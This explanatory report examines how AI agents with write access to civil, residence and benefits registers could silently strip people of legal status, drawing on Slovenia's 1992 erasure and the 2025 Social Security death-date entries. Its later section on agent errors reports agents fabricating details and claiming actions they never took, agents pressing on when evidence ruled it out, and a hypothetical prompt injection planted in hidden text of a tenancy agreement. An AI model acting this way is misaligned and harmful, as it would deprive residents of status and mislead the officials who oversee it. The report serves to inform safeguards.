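# How AI agents in civil registries and benefits systems could silently strip people of legal status, and how to prevent it

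## Registers, legal status and AI agents

A register is an official list of people and facts about them that other authorities rely on. Governments consult registers to settle who may vote, work, marry, cross a border or draw a pension. Registers often settle a person's legal status, meaning their recognised standing in law, such as citizen, permanent resident or living person. Other rights depend on this status. Governments have used software to keep many registers for decades, and some are now bringing in AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools, including changing records, without a person directing each step. An agent with access to a register could end the legal status of thousands of people without an order, a hearing or any visible event, and many of them would learn of it only when a bank or clinic turned them away.

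### What the registers hold

Civil registers record births, deaths, marriages, divorces and adoptions. A population register lists everyone who lives in a country or municipality, usually with an identity number, an address, a nationality and family links. The Nordic countries and Estonia rely on one. The United Kingdom and the United States have none, so offices there assemble similar information from tax, social security and immigration files. Residence registers mostly cover foreign nationals and record each person's permit, its conditions and its expiry date. Benefits registers record claimants' households, incomes, bank details and payments.

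Some register entries create a legal status, while others only record one that exists independently, so deleting the second kind should not change anyone's status. EU citizens who lived in the United Kingdom before Brexit had to apply for settled status, and those who have it do so only because the Home Office granted it and holds a digital record of the grant. By contrast, under EU free-movement law, a citizen of one member state gains permanent residence in another after five years of lawful residence, and the certificate only confirms it. A death entry is also only a record, since a person registered as dead by mistake is still legally alive.

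In practice, removal from a register can change nearly everything, as some 25,000 people found after Slovenia took them off its register of permanent residents in 1992. A judge can examine the facts behind an entry, but a bank clerk or an employer sees only a status field on a screen, has no way to check it and may risk a penalty for serving or hiring someone whose field is blank. Data-sharing policy increases this reliance on the register. In April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) adopted one policy that makes digital records the official source of core data and another that has offices collect data once and share it, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. People then hand over fewer papers, but fewer offices keep a separate copy that might expose a mistake.

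Before a benefits office assesses need, it usually has to establish who the claimant is, whether they live in its territory and whether they may lawfully do so. It often takes this information from registers that other authorities keep. Its software is then a downstream system, meaning one that reads a register and acts on what it finds, as an employer's right-to-work check does. A wrong address in a register can therefore stop a household's payments even when its income has not changed.

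A removal is any change to a record that ends or suspends a status or a benefit, even if the system labels it "inactive" or "pending verification". An applicant who is refused was waiting for a decision and keeps whatever they had before. A removal takes away something a person already relies on for a tenancy or a job, and because they didn't apply for it, they aren't expecting a decision. If the letter goes astray, the removal becomes a silent loss, which the person discovers only when they are next refused a service.

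### Four levels of automation

Software called "AI" varies widely in what it can do to a register entry. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents. Four levels are enough here, because two of the classes, scoring models that experts can inspect and those they cannot, both give an office a number to act on and can be merged.

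Suppose a permanent resident rents a room from a cousin, who pays the electricity bill. A letter from the registry has come back undelivered, and the office cannot confirm the address.

With a fixed rule, programmers decide the outcome in advance. For example, if a letter comes back and no confirmation arrives within 60 days, the software sets the residence field to "ended". It does this to the cousin's tenant and to everyone else whose post went missing. Anyone who reads code can find the rule, though thousands of interacting rules may be too hard for even a patient reader to follow. Rystrøm and colleagues classify the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as fixed-rule systems, and trace their failures mostly to wrongly coded rules and to policy that the software distorted. Agencies do not always understand their own software. Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over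 the algorithm it used to set home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. He says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half after the state began using the algorithm, nobody on its staff could explain how it worked.

A risk score comes from a model trained on past cases. It might give the tenant 83 out of 100 for having moved away, because many earlier residents with returned post and no electricity account had moved. The score does not itself change the register. The office can send an inspector to the residents with the highest scores, or it can have any score above a threshold fill in the same "ended" field and so trigger a removal. Past enforcement also affects the score. If inspectors used to visit subtenants more often than owners, the model has more departed subtenants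 to learn from.

An AI assistant built on a language model reads the file, summarises it and drafts a decision and a letter. An official signs, changes or discards the draft, and only the official makes the entry. Government Executive (2026) describes a narrower tool for food-assistance caseworkers, which answers policy questions in plain language with cited sources and leaves eligibility decisions to them. The danger at this level is that fluent text can mislead the official. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not match the actual basis of its output, and they cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

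An AI agent receives a goal, such as clearing the backlog of unconfirmed addresses, and works out the steps itself. It might search the tax and electricity records, find no account in the tenant's name, conclude that the tenant has left the address, write "departed" in the register and send a letter to that address before moving to the next file. Gulf News' *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services* describes a welcome version of this process, in which a resident asks for a visa renewal and the system checks eligibility and handles the remaining steps in the background. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that checking an agent's outputs afterwards is no longer enough, and that officials need to monitor the process as it runs and be able to interrupt it. They add that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

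The four levels describe how much of the work software does. They are a poor guide to how much damage it can do, because permission to write to the register is set separately. A fixed rule with that permission can remove far more people from the register than an agent without it.

### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has made one of the largest government commitments to AI agents. In April 2026 its Cabinet announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office says the technology will be used for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it.

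In May the Cabinet approved a first list of federal services to convert. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives the list's four categories: services for citizens, services for residents, business services and general public services. It names no individual service, so it is unclear whether any of them can end a person's status. The Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* lists the first four federal agents, which were for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and describes them all mainly as aids to staff. None of the descriptions mentions identity or residence records.

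The authority that handles identity and citizenship was still planning its use of AI assistants in August. *"الهوية والجنسية" تستعرض مسارات ومستهدفات الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the authority's officials presented workstreams, training partnerships and common controls for adopting them at a forum in Abu Dhabi. The article does not mention any agent in service at the authority. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports that Dubai's accelerator was also still assessing possible uses in October, with hundreds to review across 33 government entities.

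Plans for status records became much more concrete in November, when the UAE government unveiled Mira, an assistant for all citizens and residents. It will start in March 2027 with a priority group of services. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) lists residency, identity documents and passport renewals among them. Mira is to draw on information from several government entities, prepare documents for the user and process requirements proactively. Officials want every UAE government service on it by the end of 2027. Two days after the announcement, the Cabinet told all federal entities to connect their services on a fixed timetable. It also approved a strategy that, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026), aims to cut the time government operations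 take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent.

Individual emirates in the UAE already use agents that complete official transactions. Ajman renewed a trade licence through an agent in July 2026, a national first according to The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026). The system notifies a business before its licence expires. If the renewal depends on a valid commercial lease, the system guides the customer through renewing the lease, then automatically continues with the licence. It requests approval along the way. In Abu Dhabi, a service called AutoGov handles licence renewals, medical appointments and other recurring tasks without waiting for a request, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *2025 DGE Highlights*. Renewing a licence changes an official record, so these agents,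 or the systems they drive, can already alter such records. The records in Ajman's case concern businesses, and neither government describes its agent as handling anyone's right to live in the country.

Renewals still deserve attention because Mira will begin with them. A residence permit expires unless someone renews it. If an agent wrongly finds a resident ineligible, or drops a case halfway because a document fails to load, the permit lapses on its ordinary date and the register shows an expiry like any other. Nobody has reported such a failure, but the way permits work makes it possible, and designers should allow for it before an agent takes over renewals.

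It is uncertain how much of the 50 per cent will involve agents that decide alone. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, considers the target achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He adds, in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Legal status is plainly such an area. There is less evidence of such agents elsewhere. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot to query the state's data systems, which means reading records rather than changing them. Rystrøm and colleagues, who use Bürokratt as their example, describe agentic systems as "still in their infancy".

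### Food assistance in the United States

American states are instead using AI to check benefit cases for mistakes, mainly in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million people buy food. States are moving quickly because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, will eventually make most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more cover 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs themselves. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) summarises what four states have bought, drawing largely on reporting by the news outlet Proof News.

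| State | Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed indicators to find inconsistencies before approval | In use | 17,500 reviews in three months; $150,000 in potential payment errors |
| Nevada | SAS Payment Integrity, which gives potential errors a risk score | In use; cost about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months |
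| West Virginia | The same SAS product | Full operation expected by early 2027; cost nearly $900,000 | None yet |
| Florida | Machine-learning technology to reduce errors | Lawmakers have approved $4 million | None yet |

These tools flag cases, and officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers make the decisions, which puts the systems at the level of the risk score or the assistant. The closest Michigan comes to software that writes to a record is a scanner that reads documents such as payslips and enters the data, which staff verify afterwards (News From The States, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). A misread figure would reach the case file before any caseworker checked it.

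The published results contain little information about accuracy. Michigan's figures come to less than nine dollars of potential error per case reviewed, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case as suspect when the person is entitled to benefits. Nevada reports no wrongful denials or delays from its system, but that is the state's own account. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union has asked Michigan whether it obtained federal approval and for evidence that its tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems states are buying "untested".

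The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, which are measured separately, so a state can improve its headline figure while eligible families go without benefits. Checks before approval mostly put applicants at risk of delay or refusal. In 2027, SNAP and Medicaid will introduce more frequent recertification, the periodic test of whether someone still qualifies. That will put more current recipients at risk, because a mistake in recertification can end a benefit their household already relies on. Axios reports that states are already giving some of this work to AI.

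None of these accounts describes an AI agent stripping large numbers of people of a status or a benefit. This is only limited reassurance, because few of the systems they describe can write to such records and silent losses tend to be discovered late. The argument for safeguards therefore rests on earlier removals by clerks and simpler software, and on what is known of AI agents from other work. From 2013, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that treated any discrepancy in the data, however minor, as fraud. According to News From The States, the system accused about 40,000 people within two years, and when the state's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93 per cent involved no fraud. Such cases are a fairly good guide to the harm agents could do by acting in bulk on weak evidence, but a much poorer guide to how often an agent would misjudge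 a single file.

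## Tracing what a register entry controls

Before anyone lets software change a register, they need a list of everything that stops working when an entry changes. The office that keeps a register seldom runs the systems that read it, so no official is likely to know the whole list. In Slovenia in 1992, clerks moved thousands of people from one register to another, and some of those people did not find out for years. In the United States in 2025, staff filled in one date field for thousands of people, and other agencies and businesses could see the result the next morning. The Slovenian removals did not involve AI, and nothing in the accounts of the American case suggests that AI played a part.

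### Slovenia's erased residents

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics. Its citizens also held the citizenship of one republic, but this made little difference to daily life because they could settle and register as permanent residents anywhere in the federation. Registration gave them access to many civil, economic and social rights. In Slovenia, they could even vote in the independence plebiscite of December 1990, according to an early ruling in *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* (2010), the case residents later brought to the European Court of Human Rights. About 200,000 of Slovenia's 2 million residents were citizens of another republic.

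Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991 and gave residents who were citizens of the other Yugoslav republics until 25 December to apply for Slovenian citizenship. According to the final judgment in the case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* (2012), 171,132 of them received it. Under the new Aliens Act, those who had not applied became aliens on 26 February 1992, two months after the deadline, and those whose applications failed became aliens two months after the refusal was final. The Act expressly preserved the permanent residence permits of other foreigners, such as Italians and Austrians, who had settled in Slovenia before independence, but it contained no such clause for citizens of the other Yugoslav republics. Legislators had considered one in 1991 but left the matter to a treaty between the successor states, which war prevented.

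On 26 February municipal clerks took these people off the register of permanent residents. According to the government, the clerks moved them to a register of aliens without a residence permit. The European Roma Rights Centre's *The Erasure* says they were moved to a passive or "dead" register, meant for residents who had emigrated or died. The official count is 25,671, although the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Anastasov and Others v. Slovenia* (2016) notes that some lost their entries after that date. Slovenians call them "the erased", a word that officials have disputed. In DW's *Slovenia's "Erased People"*, Alenka Mesojedic of the interior ministry insists that everyone "remained in the register" and lost only the rights attached to it. This distinction hardly matters for tracing dependencies, because either way they were removed from the register of permanent residents.

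The new entry led to cancelled passports only because ministry circulars linked the two. In one, dated 5 February 1992, the ministry told municipalities to keep the identity documents of citizens of other republics and to revoke and destroy their passports. In another, sent the day after the transfer, it explained that these people's papers would become invalid because their status had changed, even if the papers were formally still valid. The ministry published neither circular. A search for dependencies would have missed both if it covered only data feeds, so the search must also cover manuals, memos and standing instructions to staff.

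As a rule, the erased received no individual notice. The government said people had been informed through the official gazette, the press and, in some municipalities, personal contact. But the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had acted automatically, without prior notification and "in secret", and that the applicants had learned of the erasure only by chance. Mustafa Kurić, a shoemaker in Koper, lost his papers in a house fire in 1993 and discovered the erasure when he asked for replacements. He kept renting his workshop from the municipality until the late 1990s. Ana Mezga said she found out in 1992, after her employer cut short her maternity leave and made her redundant. Border police took Ali Berisha's passport in 1993 as he returned from visiting relatives in Germany, then deported him to Albania. Velimir Dabetić, who was working in Italy, did not find out until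 2002, when his Yugoslav passport expired and the Italian authorities refused to extend his permit.

When each person found out depended on when another office next had a reason to check. It also depended on chance, since without the fire Kurić might have carried on for years with papers that looked valid. Registering a birth could also reveal the erasure. *The Making of a Liberal Democracy* describes how a man named Todorović went to register his daughter about two years after independence. The officer destroyed his identity card and driving licence and told him that an illegal foreigner could not be registered as the father. His missing entry thus affected the record of a child born after he lost it.

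Across the group, people lost jobs, health insurance, driving licences and pensions. The erased included 5,360 children. The authorities deported some people, while others left on their own. Those who stayed could not safely leave the country, because they could not return without valid documents, and many families ended up divided between Slovenia and another republic. Cases in Slovenia's Constitutional Court concerned a driving licence, military pensions and a childcare allowance, which different offices ran under different laws but which all depended on the same register entry.

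#### Why the official counts differ

Until 2009 the official number of erased people was 18,305, based on data from 2002. The interior ministry arrived at 25,671 in January 2009, after upgrading its IT system. Nobody has fully explained the gap. Rado Bohinc, a former interior minister, told a parliamentary commission that different methods might account for it, according to *Fmr Minister*, a report by Slovenia's national news agency, STA. The chair of that opposition-controlled commission argued that the lower figure was right and the higher one a manipulation, according to STA's *Inquiry Commission Insists Increase in Number of Erased Unjustified* (2011). A difference in definition may explain part of the gap. The Strasbourg judges describe the 18,305 as people who lost their status on 26 February 1992, whereas the 25,671 also include people erased later.

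The European Roma Rights Centre cites a third government figure, 29,064, from June 2002. With totals this different, the ministry probably could not have written to everyone it had removed. Whoever runs a bulk change should therefore save the list of affected people when making it, since reconstructing the list later may be impossible.

#### Twenty-six years of repairs

In February 1999 the Constitutional Court ruled that the transfer had no legal basis, because neither the Aliens Act nor the law on the population register provided for automatic deregistration. It gave parliament six months to act. Parliament passed the Legal Status Act, which gave the erased three months to apply for a new permit, valid only from the day of issue. In April 2003 the Court found this unconstitutional too. It ordered the ministry to give people who already held new permits a decision restoring their residence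 from February 1992, without waiting for them to ask.

Parliament then passed a law setting out the procedure, but voters rejected it in a referendum in April 2004, with almost 95 per cent against on a turnout of under a third. The ministry issued about 4,000 of the decisions that year, relying on the ruling alone, and then stopped. It resumed in 2009 under a new government. By then 13,426 of the erased still had no regular status in Slovenia, and the ministry did not know where they lived.

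The law still required these people to apply to regain their status. Parliament amended it in 2010, but *The Erased* (Peace Institute, 2012) reports that applicants still had to pay a €75 fee, provide official translations, attend a hearing, and prove that they had actually lived in Slovenia since the erasure or had an accepted reason for being away. Most people who had been away for more than five years also had to show that they had tried to return. Some had to prove a deportation for which they had never received a written decision. By the end of 2011, the authorities had received 211 applications and approved 55. The Institute represented some of the applicants and sharply criticized the law, but official figures also show few approvals. By January 2016, the erased had filed 1,608 applications under the amended law and received 217 permits. Before the amendments, the authorities had granted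 12,345 of 13,600 requests, so the later figures probably reflect the hardest cases.

In June 2012 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Slovenia had violated the applicants' rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, and had discriminated against them. The judges accepted that residents could have foreseen from the published laws that they would become aliens if they did not apply, but found that residents could not reasonably have expected that being an alien would make their residence unlawful and take them off the register. Publishing a rule is therefore not enough if people cannot tell from it what they could lose.

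The Court awarded each successful applicant €20,000 for non-material harm and gave Slovenia a year to set up a compensation scheme for everyone else. Slovenia missed the deadline. Its scheme, which began in June 2014, paid €50 for each complete month of erasure. People could sue for more, but the law capped their total compensation at three times what the scheme paid. Someone erased for 200 months could therefore receive €10,000 from the scheme and at most €30,000 in total. In March 2014, the Grand Chamber had calculated the applicants' material losses alone at €150 a month.

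According to the European Court of Human Rights, final decisions under the scheme had awarded almost €22 million by February 2016. That May, the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises such judgments, closed the case. In April 2018 Slovenia's Constitutional Court annulled the cap on compensation, according to STA's *Constitutional Court annuls provision capping compensation for erased* (2018), which opened the way to larger claims 26 years after the erasure.

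### A death date in the Social Security file

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the main public pension scheme in the United States and issues the Social Security numbers that people need for work, banking and benefits. Its master file, the Numident, holds a record for everyone who has applied for a number, and each record has a field for the date of death. Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior executive at the agency, explains how the field works in a whistleblower disclosure and sworn declaration posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). Staff normally need evidence of a death, such as a certified death record or a funeral director's statement, before they enter a date. Software then copies the date overnight to a second file, the Death Master File, which federal, state and local agencies and many businesses use.

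Banks then freeze the person's accounts and credit cards. Benefits stop, and the person can no longer work legally. Schofield's disclosure also lists effects on health care, housing, utilities and driving licences. These responses make sense when someone has really died. A bank, for example, should not keep paying out from a dead customer's account. Warnings are unlikely, because an office has little reason to write to a person it believes is dead. SSA occasionally records a living person as dead by mistake, and its staff manual has a procedure for correcting the entry, which employees call resurrection. The person must go to a field office with documents, and Schofield says getting an appointment could take weeks.

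In April 2025 SSA recorded about 6,300 living immigrants as dead. *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025), the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's dated record of press reports and official documents, cites a New York Times report that the purpose was to push them to leave the country. On 7 April Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had asked SSA to stop "suspected terrorists" and "convicted criminals" without lawful status from using Social Security numbers. White House officials said the people listed were on a terrorism watchlist or had FBI criminal records. The disclosure disputes this for many of them, citing a Washington Post report that the list included a 13-year-old and that staff who checked some of the youngest people found no evidence of crimes.

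Schofield, who puts the number slightly lower, at just over 6,000, says his office refused to make the entries because it had no evidence that anyone on the list had died. An agency lawyer agreed that they would be illegal. Staff under the chief information officer made the entries anyway, giving every person the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Schofield says his team learned of this only when field offices called to ask what to do about living people whom the file listed as dead.

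By 18 April SSA had reinstated nearly three dozen people who had gone to field offices and proved they were alive. It changed the records of the whole group in early June, according to its reply to a freedom of information request. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a July New York Times report that the agency had listed about 6,300 noncitizens as "unverified" in a system that financial institutions use to check Social Security numbers. A bank could therefore still have had a reason to turn them away.

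The disclosure, which two Democratic senators published in June 2026, also alleges a much larger plan. Schofield says that in late April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent SSA a second list, of 2.7 million people to mark as dead. He says a colleague checked 25 records picked at random and found that the vast majority belonged to citizens or lawful permanent residents, only two needed further investigation of immigration status, and nobody was dead. The sample is tiny, but if it was random, probably at least three-quarters of the people on the list were in the country lawfully. Schofield also swears that he heard a Homeland Security official say on a speakerphone that the entries would either drive people to leave or bring them to offices where immigration officers could detain them. As far as Schofield knew, SSA had not carried out the plan when he retired in October 2025. These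 remain one participant's allegations, though he made them under penalty of perjury.

### Why accurate data would not have helped

Officials in both countries used a routine field for an unusual purpose. Clerks close residence entries whenever people emigrate, and SSA records deaths every day, so nobody had to persuade the downstream offices to act on these entries. An instruction to American banks to freeze the accounts of 6,300 named immigrants would have needed its own legal basis, and the banks' lawyers would have read it. Once the file contained a date of death, the banks followed their normal procedures, with much the same result.

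Both removals were also deliberate, so better data would not have stopped them. SSA staff worked until the next morning checking every record on the first list, and flagged about 40 in which the name or date of birth did not match the Social Security number. The rest of the list went through, because this check could not show whether a person was dead. In Slovenia the facts on record were mostly correct, since the people removed were citizens of other republics and had not become Slovenian. Perfectly matching people across two sets of records would have helped officials identify all 25,671 of them and remove them more efficiently.

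Both registers lacked a barrier between wanting a change and being able to make it. At SSA, one office's refusal had no effect because another office could write to the same field. The remedy is to limit who can write to a field and to keep protected logs of who did.

Schofield's account includes several moments when an employee could object, ask a lawyer or insist on a sample. An AI agent that accepts a list and a goal and makes the change itself would remove most of those moments unless its designers built them back in. The agent might refuse an instruction that looks improper, but a list of people to mark as "departed" or "deceased" looks much like routine work. These points about agents are inferences, since neither case involved one.

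The two cases differ most in speed. Slovenian residents carried paper documents that looked valid until an official examined them, so their losses came one at a time over a decade. The American entries took effect almost at once, which was harsher but also led people to start coming to field offices within days. A modern register can produce both patterns, since a bank may react overnight while a licensing office reacts only years later, when a card comes up for renewal. A list of dependencies therefore needs to record delays as well as effects.

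### Building a dependency table

The team starts with one field and one value it can take. It lists every system that receives the field automatically, then every office that looks it up by hand and every instruction to staff on how to respond. It asks the people who run each system what happens when the field takes that value, how soon, whom they inform, and whether a later correction reverses the effect without a request. If a downstream system changes an entry of its own in response, the team repeats the exercise for that entry. Where possible, the team should also change an invented person's record in a test copy of the systems and watch for a few months, because people often describe how a system should behave rather than how it does.

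Suppose the permanent resident from the previous section, who rents a room from a cousin, also works in a bakery, has a young daughter, receives child benefit and must renew her driving licence in three years. An agent has just changed her entry in the population register to "departed". The country and its rules are invented, but Slovenia's erased residents lost their jobs, health insurance and driving licences in much the same way.

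| Entry | Downstream system | Effect | Delay before the effect | Who is told | Does it reverse by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence: "departed" | Immigration office | Her permanent residence permit lapses | One night | Nobody | No, she must apply |
| Residence: "departed" | Health insurer | Her cover ends | Up to a month | The resident, by letter to the address she has supposedly left | Yes, but she still owes any bills from the gap |
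| Residence: "departed" | Benefits office | Child benefit stops | Up to a month | Nobody | Partly; payments resume, but she must claim the missed ones |
| Residence: "departed" | Local electoral roll | She loses her vote | Up to a year | Nobody | Yes, at the next annual revision, which may come after an election |
| Permit: "lapsed" | Daughter's permit file | The daughter's permit lapses too | One night | Nobody | No, it needs a separate application |
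| Permit: "lapsed" | Bank's customer checks | The bank freezes her account | Up to three months | Bank staff | No, she must bring documents to a branch |
| Permit: "lapsed" | Employer's right-to-work check | The bakery dismisses her | Up to a year | The bakery | No, and the job may have gone |
| Permit: "lapsed" | Driving licence office | It refuses to renew her licence | Three years | The resident, at the counter | Yes, if her permit is valid again by then |

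The agent changed one entry, but four of the eight effects follow from an entry in the permit file that it never touched. If the registry later discovers that she never moved and corrects her address, she regains her health cover, her right to vote and future child benefit. The permit stays lapsed, and the effects that depend on it remain. An auditor who checked only the population register would find a correct entry and might close the case.

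The delays matter just as much. Suppose she has 30 days to appeal the loss of her permit. The insurer's letter may come back undelivered, as the registry's did, so the only warning she gets in time may be a missing child benefit payment, which she might reasonably assume is late. If the bank doesn't freeze her account until the third month, the deadline will already have passed.

The team should fill in a separate table for each value the field can take, because a milder value can have very different effects. As an alternative to marking 2.7 million people as dead, SSA staff considered a special code that would alert users of the data to a possible problem with a number. According to the account posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the code would have sent people to a field office to resolve the problem without immediately disrupting their lives, and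 staff could have removed it afterwards. Schofield still had reservations, because the code would have put inaccurate information in the file and sent a great many citizens to an office for no good reason. The reported "unverified" label also needs its own table, since it may be milder than "deceased" in SSA's file but have much the same effect at a bank.

A finished table goes out of date whenever another office starts using the register. Under the UAE's policy of collecting data once and sharing it, for instance, each newly connected service could add a row. A new instruction to bank staff could also add one, and the registry would never see it. The registry therefore needs to know who reads its data, and should require each new office to supply its row before connecting.

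## Deciding which changes an AI agent may make

An AI agent handling returned letters has much of a clerk's discretion, but it works as fast as a fixed program, which can process a million files overnight. Even an agent that only compiles evidence makes small choices about what to include and how to present it, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues note in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026). Those choices can settle a case before an official opens it. Once an office has traced what each register entry controls, it needs to decide which entries an agent may change and in which direction, based on how agents go wrong.

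### How errors add up

When a registry's letter to a permanent resident who rents a room from her cousin comes back, an agent might need twelve steps to deal with her case, such as reading the envelope, finding her entry, searching the tax and electricity records and applying the rule on absence. If it gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, it gets all twelve right in about 94.2 per cent of cases (0.995¹²). That leaves roughly 58,000 cases in a million with at least one error. At 99.9 per cent per step the figure is still about 12,000, and keeping it below 1,000 requires about 99.992 per cent per step. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name.

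The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them. If they are independent, an office could easily reduce them by repeating each case. For a yes-or-no decision, running every case three times and taking the majority answer would leave about 9,800 wrong cases in a million.

Repetition doesn't help when the agent has misread a rule, because it repeats the mistake in every case. If a step has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing independently in each case, a million cases produce about 5,000 errors, give or take a couple of hundred. But if there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the agent has misunderstood the rule for everyone, then on average 199 out of 200 offices handling a million cases each will see no errors, and one will get all its cases wrong. The average is 5,000 errors per office either way. Fifty copies of one model will probably misread a rule in the same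 way, which fifty clerks seldom do unless they all rely on a misleading manual.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found this kind of error in rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 scenarios under an invented statute, each time refusing someone who qualified. When they reran those seven scenarios ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. New instructions aimed at the problem cut the wrongful refusals to four but led the model to approve 20 people who did not qualify. By April, with no announced update or change of name, the model got 67 of the 68 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The test comes from Aethis, a company with a rival product, and newer models have since replaced these, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The unannounced changes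 are more worrying, because an office that tested its agent in March would have been running a different one in April.

### Guesses, planted text and second-hand evidence

Real files have gaps, and language models sometimes fill them with something plausible. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that medical agents made up pharmacy details and providers' credentials, and claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. In some cases they cited clinical trials with fake reference numbers. A registry agent might likewise record a phone call to a resident that it never made.

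An empty search result is especially easy to misread. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes an agent that added the word "violations" to the correct search term for a clinical-trials database and got nothing back. In another database, the results ran over several pages and the agent misjudged whether it had seen them all. An agent that searches for the resident under one spelling of her name could conclude that she has no employer.

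Agents also tend to continue when the evidence shows they should not. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on matched versions of industrial quality-control tasks, in which the data either justified or ruled out the next step at the same point in the work. The agents chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 per cent when they should not have. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result that ruled out the next analysis, then ran the analysis anyway.

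The 19 per cent is a strict measure, since it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47 per cent acted on invalid evidence. Telling the agents they could stop helped some, but 12 of the 13 still got fewer than half of these decisions right. The one that improved most, from 23 to 79 per cent, also became worse at continuing when it should. Casework differs from manufacturing, but results in medicine are similar. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

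Text inside a document can also change what an agent does. A fixed program treats an uploaded tenancy agreement as data, but a language model processes the agreement and its own instructions as one stream of text. It may therefore follow a sentence in the agreement as if the office had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. A landlord who wanted the resident gone could add an instruction in tiny white type to close the entries of all previous occupants. This can also happen by accident, for instance if the file contains an old letter in which someone asked a clerk in another town to cancel a registration.

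Offices may also use several agents in sequence. *Architectural Framework for Agentic AI in Identity & Eligibility*, by Cirium and Mukherjee, two consultants at Microsoft, proposes a design in which one agent extracts data from uploaded documents, a second compares the data with the person's profile, and a third applies the benefit rules. Documents that pass are marked "Verified", and the person can reuse them in later applications. The system logs every decision and sends unusual cases to human reviewers. But if the first agent misreads the person's income and the profile has no income figure, the second agent has nothing to compare it with, and the third may treat the wrong figure as correct.

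A second model is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to agree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), models from two companies compared research proposals and gave exactly the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for human judges.

Speed makes all of these errors harder to contain. If an agent closes 20 files a minute and a fault appears at six on Friday evening, the agent will have closed 74,400 more files by eight on Monday morning. At five minutes a file, one official would need nearly four years to recheck them. Large batches can also make an agent less accurate. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent's accuracy on medical tasks fell from 73.1 per cent with 5 tasks to 16.6 per cent with 80. When a separate agent handled each task,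 accuracy fell from 90.6 to 65.3 per cent. An office should therefore start a new agent for every file.

### What current tests can tell an office

Buyers often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Rystrøm and colleagues studied whether benchmarks for agents meet public-sector needs. They used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers, after refining its instructions against their own labels for a sample of 54. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks that build on one another, and for results on cost and fairness. No benchmark met every criterion. Only 1.9 per cent of the papers reported fairness, 20.7 per cent reported cost and 77.6 per cent reported neither. Eight benchmarks had connected public-sector tasks, but these concerned courts, climate finance, logistics and security. The model's labels for which tasks were connected often differed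 from the researchers' labels, but it counted more tasks as connected than they did, so the finding that no benchmark qualified is probably sound.

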